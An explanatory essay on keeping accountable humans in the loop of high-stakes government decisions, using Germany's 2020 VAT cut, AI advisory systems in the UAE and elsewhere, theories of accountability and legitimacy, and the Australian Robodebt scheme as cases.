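# Keeping humans in the loop for high-stakes government decisions

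## What it means to keep a human in the loop of a government decision

Keeping a human in the loop means requiring a person to approve what an automated system proposes before it takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human prevents accidents; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the use of force; and to machine learning, where human feedback trains the model. Governments have since adopted it for automated decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit. As AI systems take over more of the monitoring, forecasting and drafting behind public policy, the demand that a person who answers to the public still make the consequential choices has extended to decisions by ministers and heads of government. Whether that demand makes sense depends on what such a choice consists of.

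### A tax cut in seven stages

In the summer of 2020, during the pandemic recession, Germany made a six-month cut to its value-added tax (VAT), which shoppers pay on most purchases.

The government first had to notice the slump. Lockdowns had closed whole industries, and anxious people on reduced wages were spending less. An AI system could monitor card payments, freight traffic and job advertisements and flag such a slump before the official statistics appear. The human's role at this stage is to decide what the system monitors and how bad a reading must be before it goes to a minister.

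Forecasting came next. A working paper on the cut, *Will Germany's Temporary VAT Tax Rates Cut as Part of the Covid-19 ...*, assessed whether the measure would raise household spending and output. It used a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, which simulates how households and firms change their plans when policy changes. An AI system could run many such simulations overnight, but it would have little history to learn from. Baudisch and Neuenkirch (2023), in *Costly, but (Relatively) Ineffective?*, know of only one earlier temporary VAT cut meant to stimulate demand, which was Britain's reduction of its standard rate from 17.5 to 15 per cent for 13 months from December 2008. People have most to contribute to the assumptions, such as how long the lockdowns will last and how much of the cut shops will pass on.

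Then somebody has to generate options. Canada, Denmark, Japan and the United States sent money directly to households, and Germany's own 130-billion-euro package included 300 euros per child alongside the tax cut. An AI system could draft and estimate the cost of far more alternatives than a ministry's staff could. The person's job is to look for missing options, because a minister can only choose from the options presented.

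An AI advisory system supplies analysis, forecasts, options or recommendations to someone with the legal power to decide. To recommend an option, it must rank the alternatives using weights that its users or designers choose. For example, a government can aim a cash transfer at poorer families, while a VAT cut reaches everyone who shops and favours those with the savings to buy a car early. How the system ranks the two depends partly on the weight given to helping poorer families. A human takes part in the decision by setting such weights or by finding out who has already set them.

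Only the fifth stage, choosing, has legal force. At this stage, people can sign, amend or refuse a measure. Angela Merkel, then chancellor, and several cabinet members announced Germany's temporary VAT cut late on 3 June, and parliament passed it on 29 June. *Temporary Reduction of German Vat Rates* (2020), a note to clients from the accounting firm BDO, describes the announcement as unexpected. An AI system could also take over this stage if a statute gave it the power to set the rate.

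Implementation began on 1 July. The standard rate fell from 19 to 16 per cent and the reduced rate, which covers most basic food, from 7 to 5, at an estimated cost of about 20 billion euros. An AI system could update tax software and track shelf prices daily. Prices mattered because shops could keep part of the tax cut. In a study of some 130,000 supermarket products that Baudisch and Neuenkirch cite, prices fell by 1.3 per cent on average, which implies that shops passed on about 70 per cent of the cut. A person with the power to stop, extend or supplement the measure can also intervene at this stage. There was reason to reconsider the measure in November, when stricter lockdown rules arrived shortly before the weeks in which the cut should have worked best.

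The seventh stage is reviewing, and the reviewers disagree. Bachmann, Born and colleagues, in *A temporary VAT cut as unconventional fiscal policy*, used surveys to estimate that households spent about 36 per cent more on durable goods than they otherwise would have, and that total consumption rose by roughly 34 billion euros. Another survey, by Fuest, Neumeier and Peichl, put the effect at 6.3 billion. Baudisch and Neuenkirch compared Germany with a weighted blend of similar countries that had not made the same cut. German consumption did no better than the blend in the third quarter of 2020 and worse in the fourth, though Germany's harder lockdown that winter may explain part of the gap. They concluded that cash transfers buy more stimulus for the money. An AI system could rerun all of these analyses, but a person still has to judge whether the 20 billion was well spent, and answer for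 it.

By the time a decision reaches the fifth stage, four earlier stages have shaped it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), 2025) explains that the outputs of systems that only recommend already contain intermediate decisions about which data matter and what follows from them. If the person at the end accepts the output mainly because a system produced it, the process amounts to an automated one, even if a person signs the decision.

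### In, on and over the loop

People can oversee automated decisions in three ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human over the loop, people set the system's goals and limits and review its overall results rather than each decision.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human "in" the loop from one "on" the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. A decision cannot take effect without the person in the loop, but it goes ahead unless the person on the loop intervenes. Suppose an AI system proposes cutting VAT from 19 to 16 per cent at midnight, while the finance minister is asleep. If the cut needs the minister's approval, the rate stays at 19 per cent. If the minister only has until morning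 to object, the rate falls to 16 per cent. An influential older scale of automation puts these two arrangements at adjacent levels, 5 and 6, as if the second were only slightly more automatic.

A person over the loop influences the process but never an individual decision. For example, Parliament could let a system move the VAT rate between 16 and 19 per cent whenever unemployment crosses a threshold named in the statute, and read a report each quarter. This range is a delegated band, within which the system may change the setting without fresh approval. A bad report would affect the next rate change but not the tax shoppers had already paid. If reviewers examined each change before it took effect and could block it, Baum and Laux would class them as on the loop, with a delay.

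Requiring a person's approval delays a decision. Twenty-six days passed between Merkel's announcement and the vote in parliament, which seems tolerable for a measure that was to run for six months, so speed alone is little reason to remove people from a decision like this one. Approval is harder to justify when there are thousands of decisions to make. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, describes how the ride-hailing company Grab makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute without anyone approving them. At that volume, approval also loses its value because reviewers start to approve decisions without properly checking them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it, makes this worse.

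Monitoring adds no delay while all goes well, but it requires sustained attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) identifies fading vigilance and alert fatigue as the typical failures of monitoring. AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal without instructions for each, are harder still to monitor. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents generate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Supervision from over the loop takes the least human time per decision but detects problems latest. Averages can hide a gradual drift in the system's behaviour, or harm to a small group, until the next review.

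Darapaneni and colleagues recommend combining the arrangements according to the stakes, and in government some combination is hard to avoid. One tax measure could have parliament in the loop for the rate, ministry staff on the loop for the payment systems, and an audit office over the loop for the whole measure. The label therefore applies to a particular decision, not to a whole system or ministry.

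Official usage is looser than this. The Singapore framework treats "over" and "on" the loop as the same thing. The European Commission's expert group defined "in the loop" in its 2019 guidelines as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. A veto would satisfy that definition, and the group added that in many cases such intervention is neither possible nor desirable. The group's third term, "human-in-command", comes closest to "over the loop"; *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) explains it as keeping humans the ultimate authority over the system. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) prefer to restrict the metaphor severely, arguing that indiscriminate talk of loops makes systems sound safe while obscuring what the human achieves, much as greenwashing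 makes a polluter look better than it is. Their complaint is fair against anyone who uses the phrase without saying which decision the person approves and what happens if the person does nothing.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

A high-stakes decision is a government decision whose effects are large, widely shared or hard to reverse. The German tax cut was large, affected nearly every consumer and was only partly reversible. The old rates returned on schedule, but the state could not recover the lost revenue, and households that had brought purchases forward had less left to buy in early 2021.

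Contested values and lack of precedent raise the stakes further, because they make a mistake harder to recognise. Data cannot settle whether a government should favour quick relief over well-targeted relief, or today's shoppers over the taxpayers who will service the debt. The only precedent was a single British episode. Ministers knew no more history than a machine would have known, so the lack of precedent is a weak argument for human wisdom and a better one for making sure that someone can change course.

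Much of the official guidance on human oversight is written for rulings on one person's case. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers systems that process personal data and can affect individuals' rights. The matrix in the PDPC framework bases the degree of human involvement on the probability and severity of harm to the individual or organisation that the decision is about, and the framework lists reversibility and practicality as further considerations. These tests make sense for a loan or a benefit claim but work poorly for a budget.

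An officer who checks an automated refusal of benefits has a file, a rule and usually a fact to verify, such as whether the declared income matches the records. The claimant can appeal, and an auditor can count the errors across thousands of similar refusals. A finance minister deciding on a tax cut cannot check the recommendation this way, even afterwards, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the cut. That is why careful estimates of the effect of Germany's VAT cut run from about 6 billion euros to 34 billion. The minister can still catch bad arithmetic, an absurd assumption or a missing option, but a reviewer's error rate, the natural measure of oversight in casework, hardly exists for one-off policy choices. Small adjustments under a policy rule, a formula fixed in advance that turns economic data into a policy setting, fall in between because they recur often enough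 for someone to score them.

### Who answers for the decision

People who ask for a human decision-maker usually want an accountable one. An accountable official has legal authority over a decision, must explain it, and can be sanctioned or removed for it.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a standard reference in public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question them and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum has to scrutinise it, and neither is consulting the public beforehand, because accountability concerns past conduct. Punishment need not follow, but it must be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being held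 to account from merely informing people. The forum has often delegated authority to the actor, as when parliament lends power to a minister who then reports back to it, but courts also judge officials to whom they delegated nothing.

Public offices combine these elements in different proportions. The table shows the usual pattern in a parliamentary system. In the United States, the president is both head of state and head of government.

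| Office | Authority | Must explain to | Exposure to sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Signs statutes and makes formal appointments, mostly on ministers' advice | Seldom anyone, on matters of policy | Removal for grave misconduct, if at all |
| Head of government | Leads the cabinet and sets its direction | Parliament and voters | Loss of parliament's confidence; electoral defeat |
| Minister | Decides within one department, under statute | Parliament and the head of government | Dismissal or forced resignation |
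| Independent central bank committee | Sets interest rates within a legal mandate | Parliamentary committees and the public | No dismissal over a vote; no second term, or a new mandate from legislators |
| Civil servant | Uses powers that a minister or a statute delegates | Superiors, auditors and courts | Discipline or dismissal |

A human signature proves little about who made a decision or who will answer for it. A German statute needs the federal president's signature before it can take effect, so by Baum and Laux's test the president is in the loop of every tax change. Yet nobody would say he chose the VAT rate or vote out a government because he signed. The central bank committee is harder to classify because it holds real authority and explains its decisions at length, but the law deliberately shields its members from punishment for unpopular ones. Bovens would probably still call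 the committee accountable, since he counts informal consequences such as public embarrassment, but its members are much less exposed to consequences than a minister is.

A civil servant who approves an AI system's proposals has an even narrower role. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a lender whose employee reviews about three hundred automated proposals a day. They argue that the employee's approval is a safeguard within the process and that the lender remains answerable for the result. They also hold the model's owner answerable for the accuracy of a prediction, whoever set the objective for the grounds of a recommendation, and whoever adopts the recommendation for having exercised judgement in doing so. In a ministry, this division would make the forecasting office answerable for the forecast and the minister answerable for relying on it.

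Calling for a human in the loop leaves open which decisions need a person, which person, and what that person must be able to do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. A chancellor might receive a single option, based on a forecast whose assumptions she cannot see, an hour before she must announce it. She would be in the loop, and parliament could remove her for the result, but she would have little means of judging the option or choosing another.

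## AI systems that already advise cabinets and ministries

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone furthest in giving AI a formal role in government. Under a plan announced in 2025, an AI system was to become an advisory member of the federal Cabinet in January 2026. Other governments have started with narrower tasks, such as checking draft decrees or sorting public responses to consultations. Several Irish departments forbid staff to write official documents with AI. Most of the information about these systems comes from the governments that run them, and much of it concerns plans.

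### The United Arab Emirates

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, chairs the country's Cabinet. Voters cannot remove the Cabinet, and the Federal National Council, the country's closest equivalent to a parliament, has only an advisory role. The public learns about the Cabinet's work mainly through official media.

The programme began with lawmaking, when the Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office inside its own secretariat in April 2025. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* describes a planned database that connects federal and local laws with court rulings, administrative procedures and public services. An AI system would use it to track the daily effect of laws on people and the economy, and regularly suggest amendments. The government forecast that this would speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per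 cent. Vincent Straub, an Oxford researcher quoted in The Jerusalem Post, considered using AI to predict amendments the unusual part of the plan and thought it could save governments money they usually spend on law firms. He and other researchers also warned that AI still produces false or incoherent information.

In June Sheikh Mohammed announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council (a committee of ministers that prepares Cabinet business) and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*, the system would support decisions, analyse them in real time and give technical advice. The announcement does not define "advisory member" or explain whether ministers see the advice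 before a meeting or during it, or whether they must record a reason for rejecting it.

Some reports have presented these plans as results. Middle East AI News, a newsletter that uses AI in its writing and editing, reported that the system had been tested successfully in Cabinet and had already made lawmaking 70 per cent faster. The official announcement mentions no trial, and the 70 per cent figure was a forecast for a system the Cabinet had only just approved.

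In April 2026 the government went beyond using AI for advice. It set a target of moving half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI (systems of AI agents) within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The stated purpose is "autonomous execution and decision-making", which would leave people on or over the loop, rather than in it, for at least some decisions. The government will also assess ministers and directors general on how well and how quickly they adopt the technology, so a minister who insists on approving each step will look slow by that measure.

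The target could leave ministerial decisions untouched, because half of all government operations might consist of permits, renewals and payments. The first steps suggest a focus on services like these. In May the Cabinet approved a first package of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Each ministry must form a team under its minister to carry out the change, and the government plans to train 80,000 employees. In November the Cabinet reviewed plans for Mira, an agent through which people will request government services from March 2027.

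At the same November meeting, the Cabinet approved a strategy with further numerical targets, according to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM. The targets are to cut the time taken by government operations and strategy development by at least 50 per cent, and to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90 per cent. An office could check the first target by timing its work before and after the change, but the quality target is much harder to interpret because WAM gives no baseline or method of measurement.

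The government also renamed the Ministerial Development Council, which is now the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. Its members are people, and Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, chairs it. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* says the council reviews policies, legislation and strategies from federal entities and makes recommendations to the Cabinet. It also supervises the spread of AI through the federal government, so the council that filters proposals for the Cabinet must also promote the technology that helps assess them.

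### The Cabinet AI Advisor

On 2 September 2026, the UAE Cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, a system of 32 specialised AI advisors. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, they analyse the subjects and initiatives that come before the Cabinet, including policies and draft laws. They estimate each subject's financial, economic, social and environmental impact, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and draw their recommendations from "an approved set of inputs and sources". The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system connects new topics to past Cabinet decisions and presents a final recommendation on each subject. After the Cabinet makes a decision, the system monitors its implementation.

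As described, the system takes part in nearly every stage of a decision except the choice itself. The official account does not explain how the Advisor relates to the previous year's National Artificial Intelligence System. The Advisor may be the same project under a new name, a successor or a separate system.

*Emirati experts* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, quotes participants in a national AI training programme who say that ministers keep the final decision. They expect the system to support ministers without replacing their judgement. One participant, Sultan AlRaeesi, called for governance frameworks covering transparency, validation and accountability, which suggests that he did not consider the existing arrangements complete.

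At the same meeting, the Cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions "within a governed framework", with support from agentic AI and the Advisor, so that work continues and decisions come quickly. The announcement does not specify the ministers' role. The software could draft a decision and circulate it for ministers' signatures between meetings, which would keep them in the loop. Alternatively, a decision could take effect unless a minister objects, which would put ministers on the loop.

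No published record appears to show what specific advice either system has given or whether ministers followed it. The renamed council met twice in November 2026. WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence & Development reviews national programmes* (2026) lists AI among the subjects that ministers reviewed, alongside energy, the labour market and the tax system. At the second meeting, according to WAM's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026), ministers examined reports on national strategies, proposals on public finances and draft regulations for the Cabinet. Neither account indicates what an AI adviser contributed.

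This silence is only weak evidence that ministers ignore the system, because cabinets everywhere keep advice confidential and the UAE government lists confidentiality among the Advisor's core principles. But the same secrecy prevents outsiders from testing the claim that decisions have become faster and more accurate. The dates of laws and decrees would give some evidence of speed, but to judge accuracy, outsiders would need the forecasts that ministers received and the results that followed.

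### Narrower tools in Ukraine, Egypt and Britain

Ukraine is testing AI on government decrees. Oleksandr Borniakov, the acting minister for digital transformation, described the test in an interview with the news outlet Apostrophe, which 24 Kanal relays in *Майбутнє без помилок* ("A Future Without Errors"). The system reads a decree and produces a table that identifies who would gain (the state, a financial or industrial group, or a particular business) and rates the effects on citizens and entrepreneurs as positive, neutral or negative. A minister might learn, for example, that a decree would help business but hurt ordinary Ukrainians.

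Identifying winners is probably the more useful half, because an official can check the result against the text of the decree. The three-way rating doesn't show the size of an effect, so a tiny benefit and an enormous one both count as positive. The ministry thinks the system could help expose hidden interests and corruption risks, but it has published no error rate and concedes that officials cannot yet fully rely on the results.

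The ministry's principle is that a person always stays in the loop and makes the final decision. Under its plans, the prime minister and the speaker of parliament would eventually receive an AI brief on every bill and every Cabinet decision before final approval. The ministry also thinks AI models could propose versions of the state budget. Officials might ask for one that delivers 2 per cent growth, protects military spending and raises soldiers' pay. They would set those goals but leave the model to make trade-offs among schools, pensions and everything else.

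Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindy, has described three AI applications in development with the finance and planning ministries. They would forecast public revenue, forecast the wider economy and analyse deviations in financial and economic indicators. Asharq Al-Awsat's *مصر لتنظيم استخدام «الذكاء الاصطناعي» في المعاملات الحكومية* also reports a government policy that bars the use of AI in matters that substantially affect a person or company unless an official with authority over the decision conducts a real and effective review. Like other rules written for individual cases, this one is hard to apply to a revenue forecast.

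Britain offers better evidence of actual use, though for a more modest tool. The Department for Transport worked with Google Cloud and the Alan Turing Institute to build the Consultation Analysis Tool, which reads the free-text replies citizens send when the department consults on a policy. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* explains that large language models first extract themes from the replies, and people review the list. Several models then assign each reply to themes, and an assignment stands only if a majority agree. Finally, officials examine the results, choose representative quotations and write the report. The department has used the tool for its Integrated National Transport Strategy and for changes to the rules on booking driving tests. It says work that often took months now takes hours.

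The Turing Institute published an evaluation of the tool in December 2025. It found that the chance of identifying all the main themes approaches 100 per cent with human review, but that the tool was systematically less accurate at matching replies to themes for some demographic groups. The team had chosen to concentrate scarce staff time on the list of themes. Models then match replies to themes by voting, and nobody checks each reply, so a reviewer can approve a perfect list and still receive wrong counts of how many people raised each theme. An outside evaluation would be worth having because the institute helped to build the tool, though the institute's willingness to publish an unflattering result counts in its favour.

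### Irish limits on official documents

Irish ministers set out their departments' rules in reply to parliamentary questions from Ged Nash, a Labour politician. The Irish Times collected the answers, which differ considerably between departments.

The Department of Finance bars staff from using AI to generate official content, including memos for Government, ministerial speeches and replies to parliamentary questions. Foreign Affairs forbids it for policy documents, and Agriculture forbids it for official documents generally. The Department of Health bans generative AI in official work except for approved business cases. The Department of Transport lets AI produce first drafts of some official documents, but never replies to parliamentary questions. The Department of Enterprise lets staff use AI for research, first drafts and "supporting decision making", provided they make their own value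 judgements and accept full responsibility for the output.

A memo for Government is a paper that goes to the Irish cabinet, so a ban on AI-written memos limits an AI system's direct access to ministers, but it does much less to limit indirect access. Jack Chambers, the minister for public expenditure, said his department's staff may use AI for initial background research but not to generate the memo. If that research misses an option, the memo may omit it too, even if a civil servant writes every word.

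The ministers described rules but provided no audit of whether staff follow them. Still, one advantage of the Irish arrangement is that when a member of parliament asked each department how it used AI, a named minister had to reply.

### A minister and a board member

Two governments have given AI systems titles that normally belong to people. One is Albania, where in September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, as minister responsible for public procurement. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so legal responsibility for contracts stayed with him despite Diella's title.

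Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that holds many of Kazakhstan's largest state companies, gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board in October 2025. A vote is a formal power, though often a weak one. On a board with eight human directors and one AI member, the AI's vote decides the outcome only when the humans split four to four. If all eight voted by coin toss, that would happen 27 per cent of the time. In practice, directors discuss proposals first and usually agree, so ties should be much rarer.

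The table compares the systems by formal power and by the stage at which they enter a decision. Some are still in testing or development.

| System | Formal power | Stage | Who decides or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE Cabinet AI Advisor | Advises | Assessing options; monitoring implementation | Cabinet |
| Ukrainian decree analysis | Advises, in testing | Just before the choice | Ministers |
| Egyptian economic models | Forecast, in development | Forecasting | Ministers |
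| British consultation tool | Sorts evidence | Before officials settle the options | Officials, then ministers |
| AI tools in Irish departments | Draft, where rules allow | Research and first drafts | Staff and their minister |
| Diella, Albania | Holds a minister's title | Procurement | Prime minister |
| SKAI, Kazakhstan | Votes | Choosing | Board |

### Influence without a vote

A system without a vote can still determine an outcome if it controls which options the decision-makers see. Suppose three ministers must choose between a VAT cut, cash transfers and loans to firms, and rank them as follows.

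| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | VAT cut | Cash transfers | Loans |
| Social affairs | Cash transfers | Loans | VAT cut |
| Economy | Loans | VAT cut | Cash transfers |

If the brief contains only the VAT cut and cash transfers, the VAT cut wins by two votes to one. If it contains only cash transfers and loans, cash transfers win, and if it contains only loans and the VAT cut, loans win. Whoever chooses the two options therefore decides the result, even though every minister votes freely. This example depends on the majority's preferences being circular. If one option would beat each of the others, a system could defeat it only by leaving it out of the brief. In both cases, the system has more influence over the outcome than it would usually have with a single vote on SKAI's board.

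Leaving an option off a shortlist rules it out only when ministers have no other source of options, and most have departments, parties, lobbyists and newspapers. According to the official description, the UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor assesses subjects that come before the Cabinet but does not choose them, so it would influence decisions through its impact estimates and final recommendation. The April 2025 regulatory system has more power over the agenda because it proposes amendments itself. Ministers can reject a bad proposal from it, but they are less likely to notice a law that it never flagged.

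Relying on the same system at several stages makes omissions harder to catch. Under the June 2025 plan, the National Artificial Intelligence System would advise the board of a federal entity, then the ministerial council that reviews the entity's proposal, and then the Cabinet, so an error in the system could get past all three. Ukraine's plan carries a similar risk because the prime minister and the speaker would read the same kind of brief. Parliament is supposed to question the government's reasoning, which is harder if both start from the same analysis.

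Human advisers also filter options, sometimes badly. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls policies that "four blokes from the same school" produced overnight in Downing Street, to be announced the next morning. She also criticises a 2022 directive that told prison staff in England and Wales to stop calling prisoners "residents". Officials apparently issued it without consulting decades of research on how labels affect people leaving prison. An AI system that searched the literature could plausibly have helped.

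Gilbert's larger example is less encouraging. In 2014 Britain's Ministry of Justice began handing the supervision of low- and medium-risk offenders to private companies and paying them by results. Reoffending data took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. The number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. By Gilbert's own account, the ministry went ahead without a pilot and over the objections of probation staff, although she blames such failures on questions that nobody asked. An AI adviser might have given ministers better figures to support a warning they had already heard, but they could still have ignored it.

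## Why an accountable person should decide, and the objections

People who want an accountable official to make the final decision give at least five arguments. These concern the authority that citizens grant to officials, the need for someone to answer for harm, the choice between competing values, unprecedented situations, and the risk that governments will stop needing people. An objection to one argument may not apply to the others, and the arguments call for different amounts of human involvement.

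### Legitimacy

Governments coerce people, for example by making them pay taxes they disagree with. The simplest argument from legitimacy is that citizens gave this power to particular people, through elections and laws, and not to an AI system, so a system that decides alone has no authority over anyone. But a parliament could pass a law giving an AI system the power to set a tax rate, much as it gives a central bank the power to set interest rates. The argument also does little to justify leaving decisions to ministers whom citizens never chose, such as those in the UAE.

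Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, makes an argument that would still apply after parliament passed such a statute. "Algocracy" is his term for government in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people take part in decisions, even if an official still signs them. In outline:

1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding.
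3. That reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher's first premise is that legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever doing so made its verdicts more accurate. A respectful process that reliably led to harmful decisions would also be legitimate if procedure were all that mattered.

Danaher gives three reasons for the second premise. Companies and governments keep their code secret, machine-learning systems develop rules that their own programmers often cannot explain, and each new algorithm interacts with many others. His example is an Amazon warehouse in which an algorithm puts each item wherever there is free shelf space. Workers know why the system exists and that it works, but they cannot find anything without it. Danaher argues that this much understanding is not enough when a state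 coerces people. Citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a decision, though they do not need to know every technical detail.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that those who hold power have a duty to explain their decisions to citizens in general, as well as to the person affected, because citizens need explanations to judge whether officials are using their power properly. For example, a finance minister who chose a VAT cut over cash transfers would owe voters the reasons. If the minister said only that a model had ranked the tax cut first, voters still wouldn't know whether the ranking favoured people with savings.

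The obvious objection, which Danaher takes seriously, is that an AI system may judge better than a person. When he wrote, algorithms already predicted better than human experts in some fields, and he thought they could help understaffed tax agencies find evasion. They might also treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, provided that programmers kept their own biases out. AI systems have improved greatly since then. If one reliably chose policies that saved more lives than a minister's choices would, insisting on principle that the minister decide would lead to avoidable deaths.

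However, if a system makes better forecasts, that is first of all a reason to give those forecasts to ministers. The evidence of superior judgement also comes mostly from questions whose answers someone can later check, such as whether an audited taxpayer had cheated. Nobody can check a one-off policy like the VAT cut in the same way. Still, although Danaher objects to opacity, he accepts that good results can justify some loss of understanding, and he opposes dismantling these systems altogether.

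He also doubts that human review solves the problem. A reviewer cannot meaningfully check a system that no human can interpret, and if only a few specialists can interpret it, power passes to them. On this view a minister's approval adds legitimacy only if the minister and parliament can examine the grounds for the decision.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* criticises Danaher on different grounds, arguing that opacity does not remove legitimacy by itself. It argues that opaque government loses legitimacy because it violates the public's rights and the obligations that decision-makers owe them, and that algorithms do not seem to be subject to such obligations in the relevant sense. This weakens Danaher's argument but arguably helps the case for an accountable official, since a person must owe the public an explanation if a machine cannot.

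### Answerability

Andreas Matthias gave the best-known version of the argument from answerability in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Someone can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour. A machine that learns as it operates can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict. When it causes harm, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible, which Matthias called a responsibility gap. To avoid such a gap in government, the argument goes, an official should make the decision and accept responsibility for it.

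Having an official approve the output of an unpredictable system does not close what Matthias calls the responsibility gap. The official could not foresee the system's behaviour either, so blaming them may be as unfair as blaming the programmer. They can fairly accept responsibility only if they know the system's limits and are free to reject its advice.

Another way to fill the gap is to make ministers answer for decisions even when they were not personally at fault. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, describes this convention, under which at least one elected official must answer to parliament for every government decision. A minister could answer for an AI system in the same way as for a department of 30,000 people.

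Sceptics object that such accountability often exists in name only, because ministers blame their officials, officials blame each other, and all of them have left their posts by the time anyone establishes the facts. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of this objection, because humans approved it at the highest level and investigators later spent years working out who was to blame.

### What happened in Robodebt

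Robodebt, a scheme to recover welfare overpayments, began with pilots in 2015. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview from the public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Before the scheme, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 cases a year in which a person's declared income differed from tax records. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Robodebt was meant to examine 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, with as little involvement by officers as possible.

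Software prompted recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, it spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, often a full year, and calculated a debt. Suppose someone earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, correctly reporting no income. Spread over 26 fortnights, the year's 13,000 dollars comes to 500 dollars a fortnight, so the software would record 500 dollars of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

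Under the law, benefits depended on what people actually earned each fortnight, so this method had no legal basis. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme, had debts based on averaging. The software did not learn, and anyone who understood the formula could predict its mistakes. Matthias's gap therefore could not arise, which makes Robodebt an easy case for answerability.

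In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had already warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. On 12 February 2015, the Department of Human Services, which had devised the scheme, sent Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, a document noting that the plan would need legislative change. He signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should develop the plan and work on the legal changes. The version that went to a Cabinet committee did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. The committee approved it on 25 March.

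The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019. Its own chief legal adviser had found no legal basis for the practice, and a Federal Court case was ending in the claimant's favour. The government later refunded 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and cancelled 1.751 billion in debts. The settlement with victims was worth 1.2 billion, according to The New Daily (2023), and taxpayers bore these costs.

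Holding individuals to account took much longer. Morrison became prime minister in 2018 and remained in office until his party lost the May 2022 election. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the incoming government had promised the inquiry during the campaign. In July 2023 the inquiry concluded that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. It also criticised another minister, Stuart Robert, for publicly defending the debts. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* quotes the inquiry's finding that Robert cited statistics "which he knew could not be right".

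A sealed chapter referred six people, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission first decided to take no action, but reopened the matter after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. In 2026 it published its findings that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct but referred neither to prosecutors, partly because key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

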